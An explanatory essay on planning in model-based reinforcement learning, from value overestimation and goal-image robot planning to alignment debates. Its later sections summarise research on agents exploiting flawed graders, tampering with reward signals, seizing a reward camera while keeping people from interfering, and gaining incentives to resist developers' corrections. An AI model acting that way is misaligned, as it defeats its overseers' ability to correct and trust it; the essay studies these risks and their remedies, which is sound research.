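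MRS.Q shows that planning need not ruin MR.Q's performance, but the evidence that planning improves it is weaker. The confidence intervals of MRS.Q and plain MR.Q overlap on Gym, and MRS.Q scores slightly lower on Control. MRS.Q is clearly better on HumanoidBench, but the paper has no version of it that keeps the ten value models and acts from the policy without planning, so the gain may come from the extra value models. The researchers timed MR.Q with ten value models, which took 16 hours on one task compared with 53 for MRS.Q, but they don't report its scores.

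Using the minimum also didn't fix TD-MPC2's poor performance on Gym. With ten value models, its average rose from 0.41 to 0.48, a change well within the uncertainty, so overestimation is probably not its only problem there.

The method also depends on the value models making different mistakes. Ten straight lines fitted to the rewards in the corridor would all predict 10 at position 10, so the lowest prediction would be as wrong as the others. Neural networks with different starting weights usually disagree more, but they can share an error because they are trained on the same data. The same limit applies to the planner in *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026), which subtracts a penalty from a plan's score when its value models disagree.

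### Pulling the policy towards the planner

Another approach makes the policy more like the planner, so that the value model's targets refer to actions the agent takes. Lin and colleagues train the policy to maximise the average of

Q(s, a) − α log π(a | s) + β log μ(a | s)

where μ is the distribution of actions the planner produced when the agent was in state s. The α term keeps the policy varied, and the β term draws it towards what the planner did. This takes fewer than ten lines of new code. It greatly reduced overestimation in the four tasks they checked and more than doubled TD-MPC2's average score on HumanoidBench with hands. In two tasks, a version that only copied the planner and ignored Q did nearly as well, which suggests that keeping away from untried actions mattered more than improving on the planner's choices.

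Stored actions go out of date as the planner improves. *Bootstrapped Model Predictive Control* (2025) presents BMPC, an agent that trains its policy to imitate the planner and replans in stored states to keep the examples fresh. Evers and colleagues note that the agent never carries out these new plans, so it collects no data that would expose errors in their scores. Their version therefore subtracts a penalty for uncertainty when it creates the examples. Together with other changes, such as averaging over several world models, this let it match BMPC's final performance with 57% fewer steps. They describe pessimism as a trade-off that affects tasks differently. *GEM-MPC* (2026) guides its planner with two policies, one that copies and one that explores.

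Chang and colleagues object that a planner is an unstable model to copy, since its choices change faster than the policy's during training. In their Gym tests, Lin and colleagues' method scored 0.62 and BMPC 0.54, both far below MRS.Q. This is weak evidence about the remedies, because the first two methods build on TD-MPC2, which itself scored 0.41, while MRS.Q builds on MR.Q, which scored 1.46. On Control, BMPC had the best average, at 0.86. The results on HumanoidBench with hands are better evidence for the minimum, because plain MR.Q had no such lead there and MRS.Q scored 0.58, against 0.44 and 0.38 for the other two.

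### Why continued training didn't correct the scores

In the corridor, an overestimate led the planner to the place where the error could be detected. The agents with MPC also trained on the consequences of their actions throughout, but many of their scores were still much too high after a million steps. The inflated scores were largely for actions that the policy proposed but the planner did not choose, so the agents did not train on the consequences of those actions.

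Online learning worked better when the agent acted from the same policy that its value model was trained to evaluate. MR.Q acting from its own policy overestimated far less than MR.Q with MPC, although both trained their value models with the same rule. Hallak and colleagues likewise trained new Atari agents with search from the start, and their results mostly improved with deeper search. They state that such training avoids the shift to unfamiliar states. That may be true for games with at most 18 actions, where ordinary exploration can try them all, but the results with MPC show that it isn't true in general.

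Planning can also supply useful data. Lin and colleagues note that a planner collects high-quality trajectories and quickly reaches a wide range of states. They constrain the policy but not the planner because they expect a constrained planner to explore less.

The most direct fix would be to compute every training target from the action the planner would choose in s′. Chang and colleagues rule this out because it takes too much computation: each training step uses 256 examples, and each example would need its own search. Taking the minimum requires much less computation, but it lowers a doubtful score without testing the action, so a score that is too low can persist, as in the corridor.

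## Robots that plan towards a goal image

The agents in the last section scored plans with learned predictions of reward and value, so they needed new rewards and more training for each new task. A robot can instead score a plan by how closely its predicted outcome matches a picture of the desired result, so a person can change its task by giving it a different picture.

At Meta, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (*V-JEPA 2*, 2025) built a planner that works towards a goal image and tested it on robot arms in two laboratories that do not appear in its training data.

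### From video to an action

V-JEPA 2 is a network that turns video into vectors (lists of numbers). The researchers trained it on over a million hours of internet video by having it predict the vectors for hidden parts of each clip. Predicting vectors instead of pixels lets the network ignore unpredictable details, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree. For robot control, it turns each camera frame into 360,448 numbers, 1,408 for each of 256 patches.

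The researchers then froze this encoder and trained a world model, V-JEPA 2-AC, to predict the next frame's vector from the frames so far, the arm's position and the action. Each action is seven numbers that describe the change in the hand's position, orientation and gripper opening. They trained the model on less than 62 hours of recordings from Droid, a public dataset in which people steer a Franka robot arm by remote control. The recordings included failed attempts, and the training used no rewards and no labels for the task or its success.

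To act, the robot encodes the goal image as a vector z_g and scores a sequence of actions by

E(a₁, …, a_T) = ‖ẑ(a₁, …, a_T) − z_g‖₁

ẑ is the predicted vector after T actions, and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences across all the numbers. The planner uses the cross-entropy method (CEM), a simpler relative of the planner in the last section, to search for the lowest score. It tries 800 random candidates per round and draws the next round from the mean and spread of the ten best. After ten rounds, the robot executes the mean, takes a new camera frame and starts again.

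In the tests, the robot planned only one action ahead (T = 1). Choosing each action took 16 seconds and required 8,000 predictions. The researchers also limited each movement to about 13 cm, because the training data contain few larger movements.

### Two new laboratories

Assran and colleagues collected no data from the test robots, which saw the scene through one cheap, uncalibrated camera. For comparison, they used Octo, a policy trained to imitate recorded actions. Octo had already learned from over a million robot trajectories, and they trained it further on all of Droid. Octo also takes a goal image, but it outputs actions without predicting or comparing their results.

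The table gives success rates averaged over the two laboratories, with ten trials of each task in each.

| Task | Octo (imitation) | V-JEPA 2-AC (planning) |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

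The planner succeeded in 13 of 20 trials when the task was to place a box, but in only 5 of 20 when the task was just to grasp it, even though placing a box requires grasping it. The tasks presumably had different starting conditions, so comparisons within a row are more reliable than comparisons between rows.

V-JEPA 2-AC did far better than Octo in most of the tasks that involve an object, but planning may not explain the whole gap, because V-JEPA 2-AC also had an encoder trained on a million hours of video. An imitation policy trained on the same encoder would have separated the two effects, but the researchers didn't include one. The ability to accept new goals doesn't explain the gap, since Octo has it too.

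A second comparison used the same planning method with a different world model, Cosmos, a video generator that the researchers trained on Droid to predict the results of actions. In the one laboratory where they compared the two models, planning with Cosmos reached the target position in 80% of trials and grasped the box in 20%, but never grasped the cup or placed either object. V-JEPA 2-AC placed the cup in 80% of trials and the box in 50%. Cosmos took four minutes per action even with a tenth as many candidates, so less search may account for part of the difference.

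The researchers tried camera positions by hand until they found one that worked well. The robot's base is often out of view, so the world model has to infer from the image which direction a command will move the arm, and the inferred direction rotates as the camera moves. The movements it inferred between frames were off by about 1.6 cm, when the true movements were about 5 cm.

Replanning corrects much of this error. If the hand is a distance d from its target and moves that far in a direction that is off by θ, it ends up 2d · sin(θ/2) away. For an error of 30°, that is about half of d, and the planner can try again from the next camera frame. In the reaching tests, the hand got closer with every action and ended within 4 cm of the target. The robot could recover, unlike the corridor planner, because a bad movement did little harm and left it free to move back.

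### What the distance measures

A distance of zero means that the encoder represents the predicted scene and the goal image identically. Above zero, the distance doesn't measure how many actions remain or how likely the robot is to succeed, so it isn't a value in the sense used for the other planners.

To move a cup across a table, the robot's hand must first go to the cup, which may take it further from its place in the goal image. A planner that looks one action ahead and always prefers the closer match to that image might never make that move. Assran and colleagues solved this by giving the robot three images, which showed the hand gripping the cup, the cup near its destination and the cup in place. The robot worked towards each image in turn, for 4, 10 and 4 actions. Whoever chooses these images supplies the long-term guidance that a value model would otherwise provide.

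The distance also gives every number the same weight, whether or not it matters to the task. Suppose the goal image shows the hand holding a cup at a certain spot. An empty hand at that spot matches the goal everywhere except in the few patches that should show the cup. A hand that holds the cup but stops 10 cm short may differ in more patches and so score worse.

Changes in the background should do less harm. If the light has changed since someone took the goal picture, every candidate's distance to that picture rises by about the same amount, so the ranking hardly changes.

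### Which prediction errors matter

Two world models can be equally accurate overall yet lead to very different decisions. *Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) shows this in a small grid world where an agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. Twelve numbers describe each state. Six affect what the agent should do, such as its position and whether it carries the key, and the other six describe distractions, such as a wandering object.

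Most of their world models follow the true rules and then add random noise. The amount of noise is set separately for the relevant and irrelevant numbers. The planner simulates all 256 sequences of four moves and scores the last state of each with the exact optimal value. Because the scoring is exact, any loss of success comes from errors in the predictions.

Two of these models had total errors within 1% of each other, yet the planner reached the goal in 97% of episodes with one and 37% with the other. The more successful model had noise only in the irrelevant numbers. Across 55 models, including seven learned ones, total error had a rank correlation of −0.25 with success. Counting only errors in relevant numbers, weighted by how much changing each number alters the optimal value, gave a correlation of −0.84.

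Which details are relevant depends on the task. When the researchers made a previously irrelevant colour determine which of two goals was safe, the ranking of the models reversed. Learned models could also have a low average error but be wrong about rare events that the whole task depends on.

Part of the result follows from the design, because the planner uses only the six relevant numbers and errors in the others cannot affect it. A planner that uses distance to the goal has no such filter. V-JEPA 2-AC's score includes every patch, so a mistake about a shelf in the background can change which action is chosen if the mistake differs between actions. Filtering would require knowing which numbers matter. In the grid world, the researchers got the weights by solving the game exactly, and they report that estimating them from a learned model did not work well.

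### Errors that grow with the length of the plan

The cost of wrong predictions has a simple limit when the score is a distance. Let D(a) be the true distance from the goal after plan a, and D̂(a) the predicted one. By the triangle inequality, the two differ by at most the prediction error ‖ẑ(a) − z(a)‖₁, where z(a) is the vector of the real outcome. Suppose this error is at most δ for every plan the planner considers. If it chooses â and the best plan was a*, then

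D(â) ≤ D̂(â) + δ ≤ D̂(a*) + δ ≤ D(a*) + 2δ

The chosen plan therefore ends at most 2δ further from the goal than the best one. But δ has to cover every plan considered, including those least like the recorded behaviour.

Longer plans usually make δ larger, because each prediction starts from the previous one. Song and Cai (2026), in *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models*, analyse this growth in world models that represent an environment as a network of linked items, such as software tools that call one another. If every step multiplies the existing error by at most ρ and adds at most ε, the error after k steps is at most

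ε(ρᵏ − 1)/(ρ − 1)

They prove that the return lost by planning with such a model is at most a multiple of the discounted sum of these errors, plus a term for errors in the reward model. With γ = 0.99, going from 10 imagined steps to 30 raises the first term about fivefold if ρ = 0.9 and about 19-fold if ρ = 1.1. When the model also predicts which items are linked, errors about links and errors about items can increase each other, and the combined error then grows at a higher rate than either would separately.

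These are upper limits, and they were very loose in the researchers' own tests. Across seven network shapes, the estimated growth factor ranged from about 9 to 225 per step, but the typical error hardly changed between steps 4 and 32. All three runs on a shape with a factor of 24 broke down completely, but none did on the shape with 225, so the estimate was a poor predictor of which models would fail.

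V-JEPA 2-AC largely avoids this growth in prediction error by looking only one action ahead, but it then needs intermediate goal images. When the researchers had it predict a longer sequence and converted the predicted vectors back into pictures, the cup ended up slightly lower than in the real recording.

### Following the gradient

CEM needs thousands of predictions for each action. Gradient-based planning can avoid most of them. The planner starts with random actions and, because the world model is a neural network, can calculate how a small change to each one would affect the predicted distance. It then adjusts them all in the direction that lowers that distance. Assran and colleagues suggest this method as one way to make V-JEPA 2-AC faster.

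Agrawal, Kalra and colleagues (2025) found in *Closing the Train-Test Gap in World Models for Gradient-Based Planning* that gradient-based planning can exploit the world model's mistakes. They used DINO-WM, which combines a frozen image encoder with a learned predictor. On 50 maze problems, they compared the predicted distance from the goal with the real distance, which they measured by running each plan in a simulator and encoding the result. Gradient-based planning lowered the predicted distance but not the real one. The cross-entropy method (CEM) lowered both and left almost no gap between them.

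The goal distance and the world model were the same in both cases, so the search method determined whether the planner's scores could be trusted. CEM compares sampled plans, while gradient-based planning adjusts the actions step by step. This resembles the difference between best-of-N and methods that keep revising an answer. The researchers suggest that the gradient may carry the actions into states unlike any in the training data, or that the score may vary so irregularly with the actions that the planner gets stuck in false low points.

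They tried a remedy for each. In online correction, they ran the gradient planner's plans in the simulator and trained the world model on what really happened. In adversarial training, they changed the encoded state z and the action a slightly, in the direction that increased the prediction error most, and trained the model to predict the original next state z′ anyway:

min_θ E[ max ‖f_θ(z + δ_z, a + δ_a) − z′‖² ]

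Here f_θ is the world model with weights θ, and the maximum is over small changes δ_z and δ_a. The table shows success rates over 50 problems per task.

| Task | Gradient, original model | Gradient, online correction | Gradient, adversarial training | CEM, original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push a T-shaped block | 76% | 76% | 92% | 92% |
| Steer a ball through a maze | 68% | 88% | 98% | 92% |
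| Go through a door to another room | 80% | 80% | 96% | 82% |
| Reach a point with a two-joint arm | 42% | Not tested | 76% | 66% |

With adversarial training, gradient-based planning matched or beat the cross-entropy method (CEM) on these tasks in about a tenth of the time. Many of the smaller differences are within the uncertainty.

Adversarial training makes the model's predictions less sensitive to small changes, which removes many of the false low points and makes the scores harder to exploit. The model gets no new data about unfamiliar states, and it doesn't learn what follows from a slightly different action, because the target is still the original outcome.

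Agrawal and colleagues conclude from the weak results of online correction that more data alone will not make gradient-based planning work, but this goes further than their evidence. The corrections raised success in the maze by 20 points, and each model made only one pass over 500 to 6,000 corrected plans. In Shooter, by contrast, Talvitie's agent gathered new data from its current planner in every round.

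LeWorldModel (2026), a newer system, also has this weakness. It has a safeguard against the encoder giving every image the same vector, which would make prediction trivial and every goal distance zero. Gradient-based planning with LeWorldModel solved 72% of the block-pushing problems and 74% of the door problems, and adversarial training raised these rates to 82% and 80%.

CEM works less well when each action includes more numbers, because its random samples cover less of the space of possible actions. On a task with recordings of people, where each action sets 48 numbers for a whole body's pose, CEM did worse than gradient-based planning on the longest plans, even with the original model.

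### LeCun's cost module

Yann LeCun proposed a general design for such agents in 2022. He also co-authored both *V-JEPA 2* and the study by Agrawal and colleagues. According to *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he was Meta's chief AI scientist and is now executive chairman of AMI Labs.

In slides for a talk, LeCun (2022) describes an actor that proposes actions, a world model that predicts the resulting states, and a cost module that scores them. The agent searches for the actions with the lowest total cost. The cost module has a fixed part, the intrinsic cost, and a part called the critic, which learns to predict future intrinsic cost. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* gives damage to the agent and violations of hard-coded constraints as examples of what the intrinsic cost measures. The intrinsic cost is a reward function with its sign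 reversed, and the critic is a value model. A policy can also learn to copy the planned actions, so the agent can later act without planning.

LeCun presents this design as a path to AI that people can control and steer. The agent acts to minimise its cost, so whoever writes the intrinsic cost decides what it works towards. He wants the intrinsic cost to be immutable to prevent "uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". V-JEPA 2-AC supports a modest version of the claim, since people can change what the robot does by giving it a new goal image, without retraining it.

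In *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes objects that the critic learns from costs the agent has already incurred but must score plans that may be unlike anything the agent has experienced. The planner makes this worse because it searches for the plan with the lowest predicted cost, so it will tend to find plans whose cost the critic underestimates.

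Byrnes argues that the fixed part could have the same problem. LeCun's examples of intrinsic cost include a drive to perceive joy in nearby people, which nobody can write as a few lines of code. Byrnes assumes that people would rate video frames, and designers would train a network on the ratings and then freeze it. That network would still have to extrapolate. In his example, an agent finds that films of happy people get good scores, then adds odd textures to the films to get even better scores. LeCun's paper doesn't specify how to build the intrinsic cost, and Byrnes acknowledges that he is guessing. He adds that other proposed drives, such as avoiding hunger and pain, would give an agent reasons to resist human control.

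The goal-image experiments support the technical core of this objection. DINO-WM measures distance to the goal with a fixed formula and no critic, but gradient-based planning still found plans that scored well and failed. Making a cost function immutable prevents the formula from changing, but the world model can still give it wrong predictions.

If the encoder keeps learning, the vectors that a frozen cost network receives may also change in meaning. A similar problem occurred in Shooter, where a reward model stopped fitting when the world model changed. Goal distance avoids this problem because the new encoder can re-encode the goal image.

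Adding a critic to V-JEPA 2-AC might remove the need for people to supply intermediate images, since the critic could estimate the cost beyond the next action. But the robot would then rely more on extrapolated scores, which risks the kind of overestimation that occurred when MR.Q planned with a value model.

Byrnes also makes the larger claim that an agent built this way would probably end up with strange and unpredictable motivations. The robot tests can't settle this, because V-JEPA 2-AC chooses among single movements of at most 13 cm, and when it fails, it drops or misses a cup. Byrnes is concerned with agents that could invent new technology, and such agents would have far more plans to search.

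## A thought experiment: the agent that maximises a plan grader's score

Byrnes worries about agents that have far more plans to search than a robot arm has movements. Alex Turner examined such an agent in a series of essays in 2022, the first written with Garrett Baker. An actor proposes plans for making diamonds, and a grader predicts how many diamonds each plan will yield. The actor's goal is to find the plan with the highest grade, although the developers want diamonds. Turner argues that a sufficiently capable actor will not make diamonds.

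The grader may be a reward model, a simulated person or a formula. It doesn't have to be a device in the world, because the agent can apply it to plans internally. The argument therefore doesn't require the agent to tamper with anything.

Turner compares two ways a mother might get her son to work hard at school. In one, she makes him care about doing whatever she would rate as hard work, so he chooses plans by consulting a mental model of her ratings. She has a crush on the gym teacher, which slightly raises her rating of any plan that involves the gym, so he starts spending time there. As he becomes more intelligent, he studies the model and finds that drawing odd symbols on a blackboard while tilting his head at a certain angle makes the model return a rating of 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. In the other version, she makes him care about working hard, and he has no reason to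 look for such symbols.

### What the argument needs

Turner later clarified that an agent is a grader-optimiser only if the grader's output is the main or only thing it optimises. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend a day with a brother and picks the one that sounds most fun doesn't qualify.

The space of plans has to be vast. With 10 possible actions at each of 100 steps, there are 10¹⁰⁰ plans. Turner expects little trouble when the agent has few actions to choose from, but thinks an agent whose actions include three-paragraph texts would find seriously deceptive texts. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10¹²⁰⁰ strings of 300 words.

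The thought experiment only works if the grader overrates some plans. Turner is about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an actor as intelligent as itself, and about 90% confident even if the grader is somewhat more intelligent than the actor. Turner accepts that there are trivial exceptions, such as a grader that gives 1 to a single listed plan and 0 to everything else. That grader can't be exploited, but its designers must already know the plan they want. Turner therefore limits the claim to plans that people couldn't have specified themselves.

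The errors also have to be large, and a huge plan space doesn't guarantee that. If every grade carried independent normal noise of standard deviation s, choosing the highest-graded of N plans would produce an expected overestimate of at most s√(2 ln N), which is 3.7s for 1,000 plans and only 21.5s for 10¹⁰⁰. An agent that compared every possible plan would then overrate its choice by a moderate amount and would still tend to choose a good one. Turner's conclusion holds only if the evaluator gives grades like 10 million to plans so rare that ordinary testing never finds them. Learned evaluators do make mistakes of this kind. KataGo's value output, for example, gave it over a 99% chance of winning games that it was about to lose.

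The search has to reach those plans. Best-of-N usually doesn't, because the language model seldom proposes them. A planner that stays close to plans people have already tried has similar protection, but it finds few new plans.

Finally, the argument assumes that the grader doesn't improve as fast as the actor. Checking a plan is often easier than devising one, so developers might be able to keep the grader ahead. Turner replies that this advantage disappears when the plan's author knows how the grader works and is trying to fool it. The nine rounds of defence for KataGo partly support this reply. Each retrained network lost to a slightly different attack, although the attacks were hard to find.

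### An agent that steers its own search

In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022), Turner calls robust grading unnecessary, extremely hard and unnatural. His alternative is an agent that values diamonds instead of grades. He defines a value as an influence on decisions that was built by past reinforcement and is active only in some situations. Someone who values candy has thousands of these influences, such as reaching for candy on seeing it or planning to get some when hungry, and would still value candy after losing a few of them. Turner concludes that values can have flaws, whereas a grader must be right about every plan that can be reached by a search maximising its score.

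The agent's values also affect what it thinks about next. Suppose it could either improve its method of making diamonds or search through plans that involve simulating a manipulative superintelligence. It predicts that the simulation would trick it into approving a plan that makes few diamonds, so it works on the method instead of searching through those plans.

Turner's first code sketch of such an agent starts with an empty plan and samples five changes. It accepts a change that raises the predicted number of diamonds, and repeats until no change helps. This is still a search guided by a score. In a thousand rounds, the agent examines up to 5,000 plans, many of them built on plans it accepted earlier, as in methods that keep revising an answer. Any protection has to come from which changes the agent thinks of and how well it predicts its own mistakes.

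Such predictions help with dangers that the agent can recognise in advance, as people recognise a confidence trick. They would not have helped the corridor planner, because nothing marked its score for position 10 as a guess. A commenter called tailcalled gave a similar example, in which the boy who values hard work reads some popular neuroscience, concludes that surgery would cure his distraction, and asks a friend to operate. Turner agreed that this could happen, but he claims that because the boy isn't looking for such errors, he should make fewer of them than an agent that is.

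### Where the critics disagree

Rohin Shah, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, considers the argument against grader-optimisers important but denies that it favours Turner's alternative. He argues that any useful AI system has to carry out strongly selected plans, and that these plans turn out badly if the selection is slightly off target, whether the target is a grade or a value.

Turner points out that people usually consider two or three plans, not all possible ones. Shah replies that considering few plans doesn't by itself make an agent safe, because it matters how those plans were generated. If the agent's plan generator searched a million drafts to produce each of three candidates, most of the selection took place before the agent compared them. The generator might be safe if it proposed only plans similar to ones people had already tried, but developers will eventually want new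 ones. It might draw on some safe set of plans, but someone would have to identify that set. The agent's values might instead shape the candidates, but then those values would have to be right.

Training can easily instil the wrong values. In Shah's example, a trainer mistakes pictures of diamonds for real ones and rewards the agent for producing them, so it learns to favour plans that produce pictures. Turner answers that values can vary without disaster, since a pupil who cares slightly more about grades and one who cares slightly more about learning will both do well at school. This is a good answer when an influence is weak or missing, but not when it favours the wrong thing. The CoinRun agent, for example, ran past the coin even though it had nothing to deceive.

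Shah also sees an advantage in graders. Someone who trains values into an agent has to choose in advance whether to reward diamonds or sapphires, whereas a grader can give higher scores to plans that leave the choice open and help people decide.

Byrnes distinguishes an agent that grades plans from one that pursues high grades. He thinks people grade plans whenever they act on what feels like a good idea. An agent pursues high grades only if its world model includes its own grader and it tries to make that grader's output high, much as a hedonist tries to have good feelings. Turner found nothing to disagree with here.

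But Byrnes doubts that replacing grades with values removes the conflict. The agent pursues diamonds as it understands them, which may not be how the programmer understands them. Where their concepts differ, the agent will find something that it regards as a clever way to make diamonds and the programmer regards as a loophole. The conflict that Turner sees between actor and grader becomes a conflict between agent and programmer, which is easier to overlook.

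The corridor planner described earlier had no representation of its reward model and no desire for high scores. It chose an overrated position because it took the largest of several scores. Turner's argument about motive therefore doesn't apply to it, but his argument about strong search over flawed scores does.

### Could the agent discount its own errors?

An agent might take its grader's mistakes into account. Vivek Hebbar, whose comment Turner quotes, imagines having the grader score the plan "search widely and do whatever I score highest". If the grader can predict that such a search would find plans it scores too highly, it gives the plan a low score, and the agent doesn't search that way.

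A more exact version uses the same split between quality and normal error as in best-of-N. If quality has mean 0 and variance 1 and the error has variance v, the expected quality of a plan with score x is

x / (1 + v)

Suppose a familiar plan has a score of 2 and v = 0.1, and a strange plan has a score of 5 and v = 9. Their expected qualities are 1.8 and 0.5, so an agent that makes the correction chooses the familiar plan. If the agent wrongly believes that v = 0.1 for the strange plan too, it expects that plan to have a quality of 4.5 and chooses it.

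The correction therefore depends on how well the agent estimates the scores' reliability. A wide search will tend to find plans whose scoring errors the agent has underestimated, a warning that Turner quotes from the online encyclopedia Arbital. Taking the lowest of several value models' scores has the same weakness when the models share an error.

### Can developers do without such planners?

A commenter under *some of my disagreements with list of lethalities* argues that planning against a learned reward is sometimes unavoidable. An agent that has no existing behaviour to copy and can't practise at length by trial and error has to rely on a world model. The true reward isn't available in that model, so the agent can only make progress by optimising a learned one.

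Wei Dai raises the worry that if careful developers build agents that don't search for the highest score, those agents may be outcompeted by other developers' agents that do. Turner thinks the reverse, because an agent that searches every plan must spend effort finding plans that would fool it and defending itself against them.

Dai also points out that people are already agents of the kind Turner recommends, yet they invent and join destructive cults. An AI system as capable as a society might have to do as much thinking as that society, and so come across as many dangerous ideas. In response, Turner became somewhat more worried about dangerous ideas, but he considers coming across them a separate problem from seeking them out.

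### Outcome, grade and signal

The phrase "maximising the evaluation" can describe three different planners. The first scores each predicted outcome by the standard it holds now. The second scores a plan by the grade an inspector will later give it, and the third by the reward signal the planner will later receive. In the example below, the agent is supposed to make diamonds. An inspector counts them, and a cable sends the count to the agent as reward.

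| Plan | Diamonds made | Score by the agent's present standard | Grade the inspector will issue | Signal the agent will receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build a better diamond press | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Make glass that fools the inspector | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Rewire the cable | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000,000 |
| Exploit a flaw in the present standard | 0 | 5,000 | 0 | 0 |

The planner that maximises the signal rewires the cable, and the one that maximises the inspector's grade makes glass. A planner that judges plans by its current standard rejects both, because it correctly predicts that neither produces diamonds. It builds the press unless its search finds the last plan.

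Turner's thought experiment concerns the last row. The boy at the blackboard is in the same position, since he consults his own model of his mother and doesn't need to influence her. The planners in the earlier cases also used present standards, so they had no reason to interfere with a future grade or signal.

### When tampering pays

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analyse when an agent gains by interfering with the process that produces its reward. Suppose the reward function has settings θ that the agent can change. A planner that cares about the reward it will receive maximises

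Σₖ R(sₖ; θₖ)

where sₖ is the state at future step k and θₖ are the settings at that step. Changing the settings can raise this sum. Their remedy is to score the whole future by the settings in force now:

Σₖ R(sₖ; θ₀)

In one grid-world example, an agent should collect diamonds, but it can also alter the reward function so that rocks count. An agent that judges futures by the original reward function gains nothing from this change, because that function gives rocks no value.

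This remedy can give the agent a reason to protect its settings. If it expects its later self to follow whatever settings are then in force, a change would lead that later self to collect fewer diamonds, so the agent gains by preventing changes, including corrections by its developers. Everitt and colleagues show that the agent has no incentive to make or resist changes if it plans as though its later self will keep using the present settings. However, it may start plans that it later abandons.

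An agent can also corrupt its observations without changing the reward function, for instance by holding a picture of diamonds in front of the camera. Everitt and colleagues propose scoring the agent's beliefs about the world instead of its observations. The agent then gets no reward for the picture, as long as its world model represents it as a picture.

Each of these designs removes a reason to tamper, but none makes the reward function correct. A planner that used all of them could still choose the plan in the last row of the table.

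### The box and the camera

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022) argue in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably pursue its reward signal even if its developers intended otherwise. They imagine a box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how well the world is going. A camera reads the number and sends it to the agent as reward. The agent has to work out from experience whether its reward depends on the number on the box or the number the camera reads, and both hypotheses fit all its data.

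The agent can test its hypotheses about where the reward comes from by putting a piece of paper with "1" written on it in front of the camera. The reward does come from the camera, so the test favours that hypothesis. The agent then gains by securing permanent control of the camera and using as many resources as it can to keep people from interfering.

The argument relies on six assumptions, which in simplified form are:

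- The agent generates hypotheses about its environment at least as well as a person does.
- It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of learning.
- It has no strong built-in bias towards the box hypothesis.
- Testing the hypotheses costs little, whichever is true.
- With enough possible actions, some way of taking control of the reward probably exists.
- The agent can outmanoeuvre people who try to stop it.

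A small calculation shows how these work together. Suppose honest work earns 0.5 per step, so with γ = 0.99 it is worth 50 in total. If the camera hypothesis is true, the paper earns 1 per step, or 100 in total. A one-step test earns 1 if the camera hypothesis is true and 0 if it is false, and afterwards the agent does whatever pays more. If p is the probability it gives to the camera hypothesis, testing is worth

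100p + 49.5(1 − p)

This exceeds 50 when p is above about 1%, so even an agent that strongly favours the box hypothesis would run the test. But suppose p is 50%, and people may switch the agent off after the test, leaving it with no further reward. Testing then gives a higher expected reward only if the chance of being switched off is below one in three. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on the last assumption, that people would lose the contest.

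The assumption about bias is also open to dispute. Training might produce an agent that cares about the box, or about something else, without treating its goal as a question to investigate. Turner calls reward tampering relatively improbable because he doesn't expect reward to become a trained agent's goal. But his argument was about model-free training, while Cohen and colleagues describe an agent that plans with hypotheses about reward.

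Most planners in the earlier cases don't fit that description either. The corridor planner fits one straight line to its rewards and never compares it with another hypothesis. V-JEPA 2-AC receives no reward signal it could take over. The closest match is the robot that pushes a ball up a table, since its planner assigns value to information about its reward model. But the robot has neither the actions nor the understanding to interfere with its reward, so it meets only part of the description.

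Cohen and colleagues accept that other designs might avoid the problem. They discuss agents that imitate people, physically isolated agents that care only about the near future, and agents that are pessimistic about untested actions.

### Sampling from the best ordinary plans

Taylor (2016), in *Quantilizers*, proposes a planner that limits how strongly it selects for high scores. It starts with a base distribution B over plans, such as the probability that a trusted person would choose each one. It ranks the plans by score, keeps the top-scoring plans that together hold a fraction q of B's total probability, and picks one of them at random in proportion to its probability under B.

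No plan becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under B. For any cost c(p) that is never negative, the expected cost therefore satisfies

Σ Q(p) c(p) ≤ (1/q) Σ B(p) c(p)

where Q(p) is the quantilizer's probability for the plan. The bound holds even if the designers don't know what the cost is or which plans carry it.

Suppose one ordinary plan in a million is a disaster that gets the highest grade. A planner that finds and takes the top-scoring plan always chooses the disaster. The table shows how a quantilizer would do if the scores of ordinary plans were approximately normal.

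| Fraction kept (q) | Average score of the chosen plan, in standard deviations above the mean | Chance of choosing the disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (imitation) | 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 10% | 1.75 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 1% | 2.67 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.01% | 3.96 | 1 in 100 |

Reducing q from 1% to 0.01% multiplies the risk by 100 but adds only 1.3 standard deviations to the score. The 1% quantilizer has the same limit as best-of-100.

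The guarantee weakens over repeated choices. If an agent quantilizes each step separately with q = 1%, a disaster that requires three particular steps in a row can become a million (100³) times as likely. Quantilizing whole plans avoids this multiplication, but the agent then needs a base distribution over them.

Turner asks where that distribution would come from and whether any threshold would select mostly plans that yield real diamonds. A uniform distribution over all possible plans wouldn't help, because the bound only limits harm relative to the base distribution, and nobody knows that random plans are safe. People's ordinary plans are a better base, but they limit what the agent can achieve. If people would come up with a brilliant plan once in a trillion tries, the 1% quantilizer would choose it at most once in 10 billion.

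### Asking a person about unfamiliar plans

A planner can also stop and ask for help when its best plan is unlike anything it has had feedback on. Cohen and Hutter (2020) analyse an idealised agent of this kind in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. The agent considers a set of possible world models, judges each course of action by the lowest expected reward that any of them predicts, and sometimes hands control to a human mentor. Under an assumption about which models the agent considers, Cohen and Hutter prove that it is very unlikely to cause an unprecedented event if it is pessimistic enough. They also prove that it eventually does at least as well as the mentor while asking less and less often. A practical version would have to approximate the set of models and the search for the worst one.

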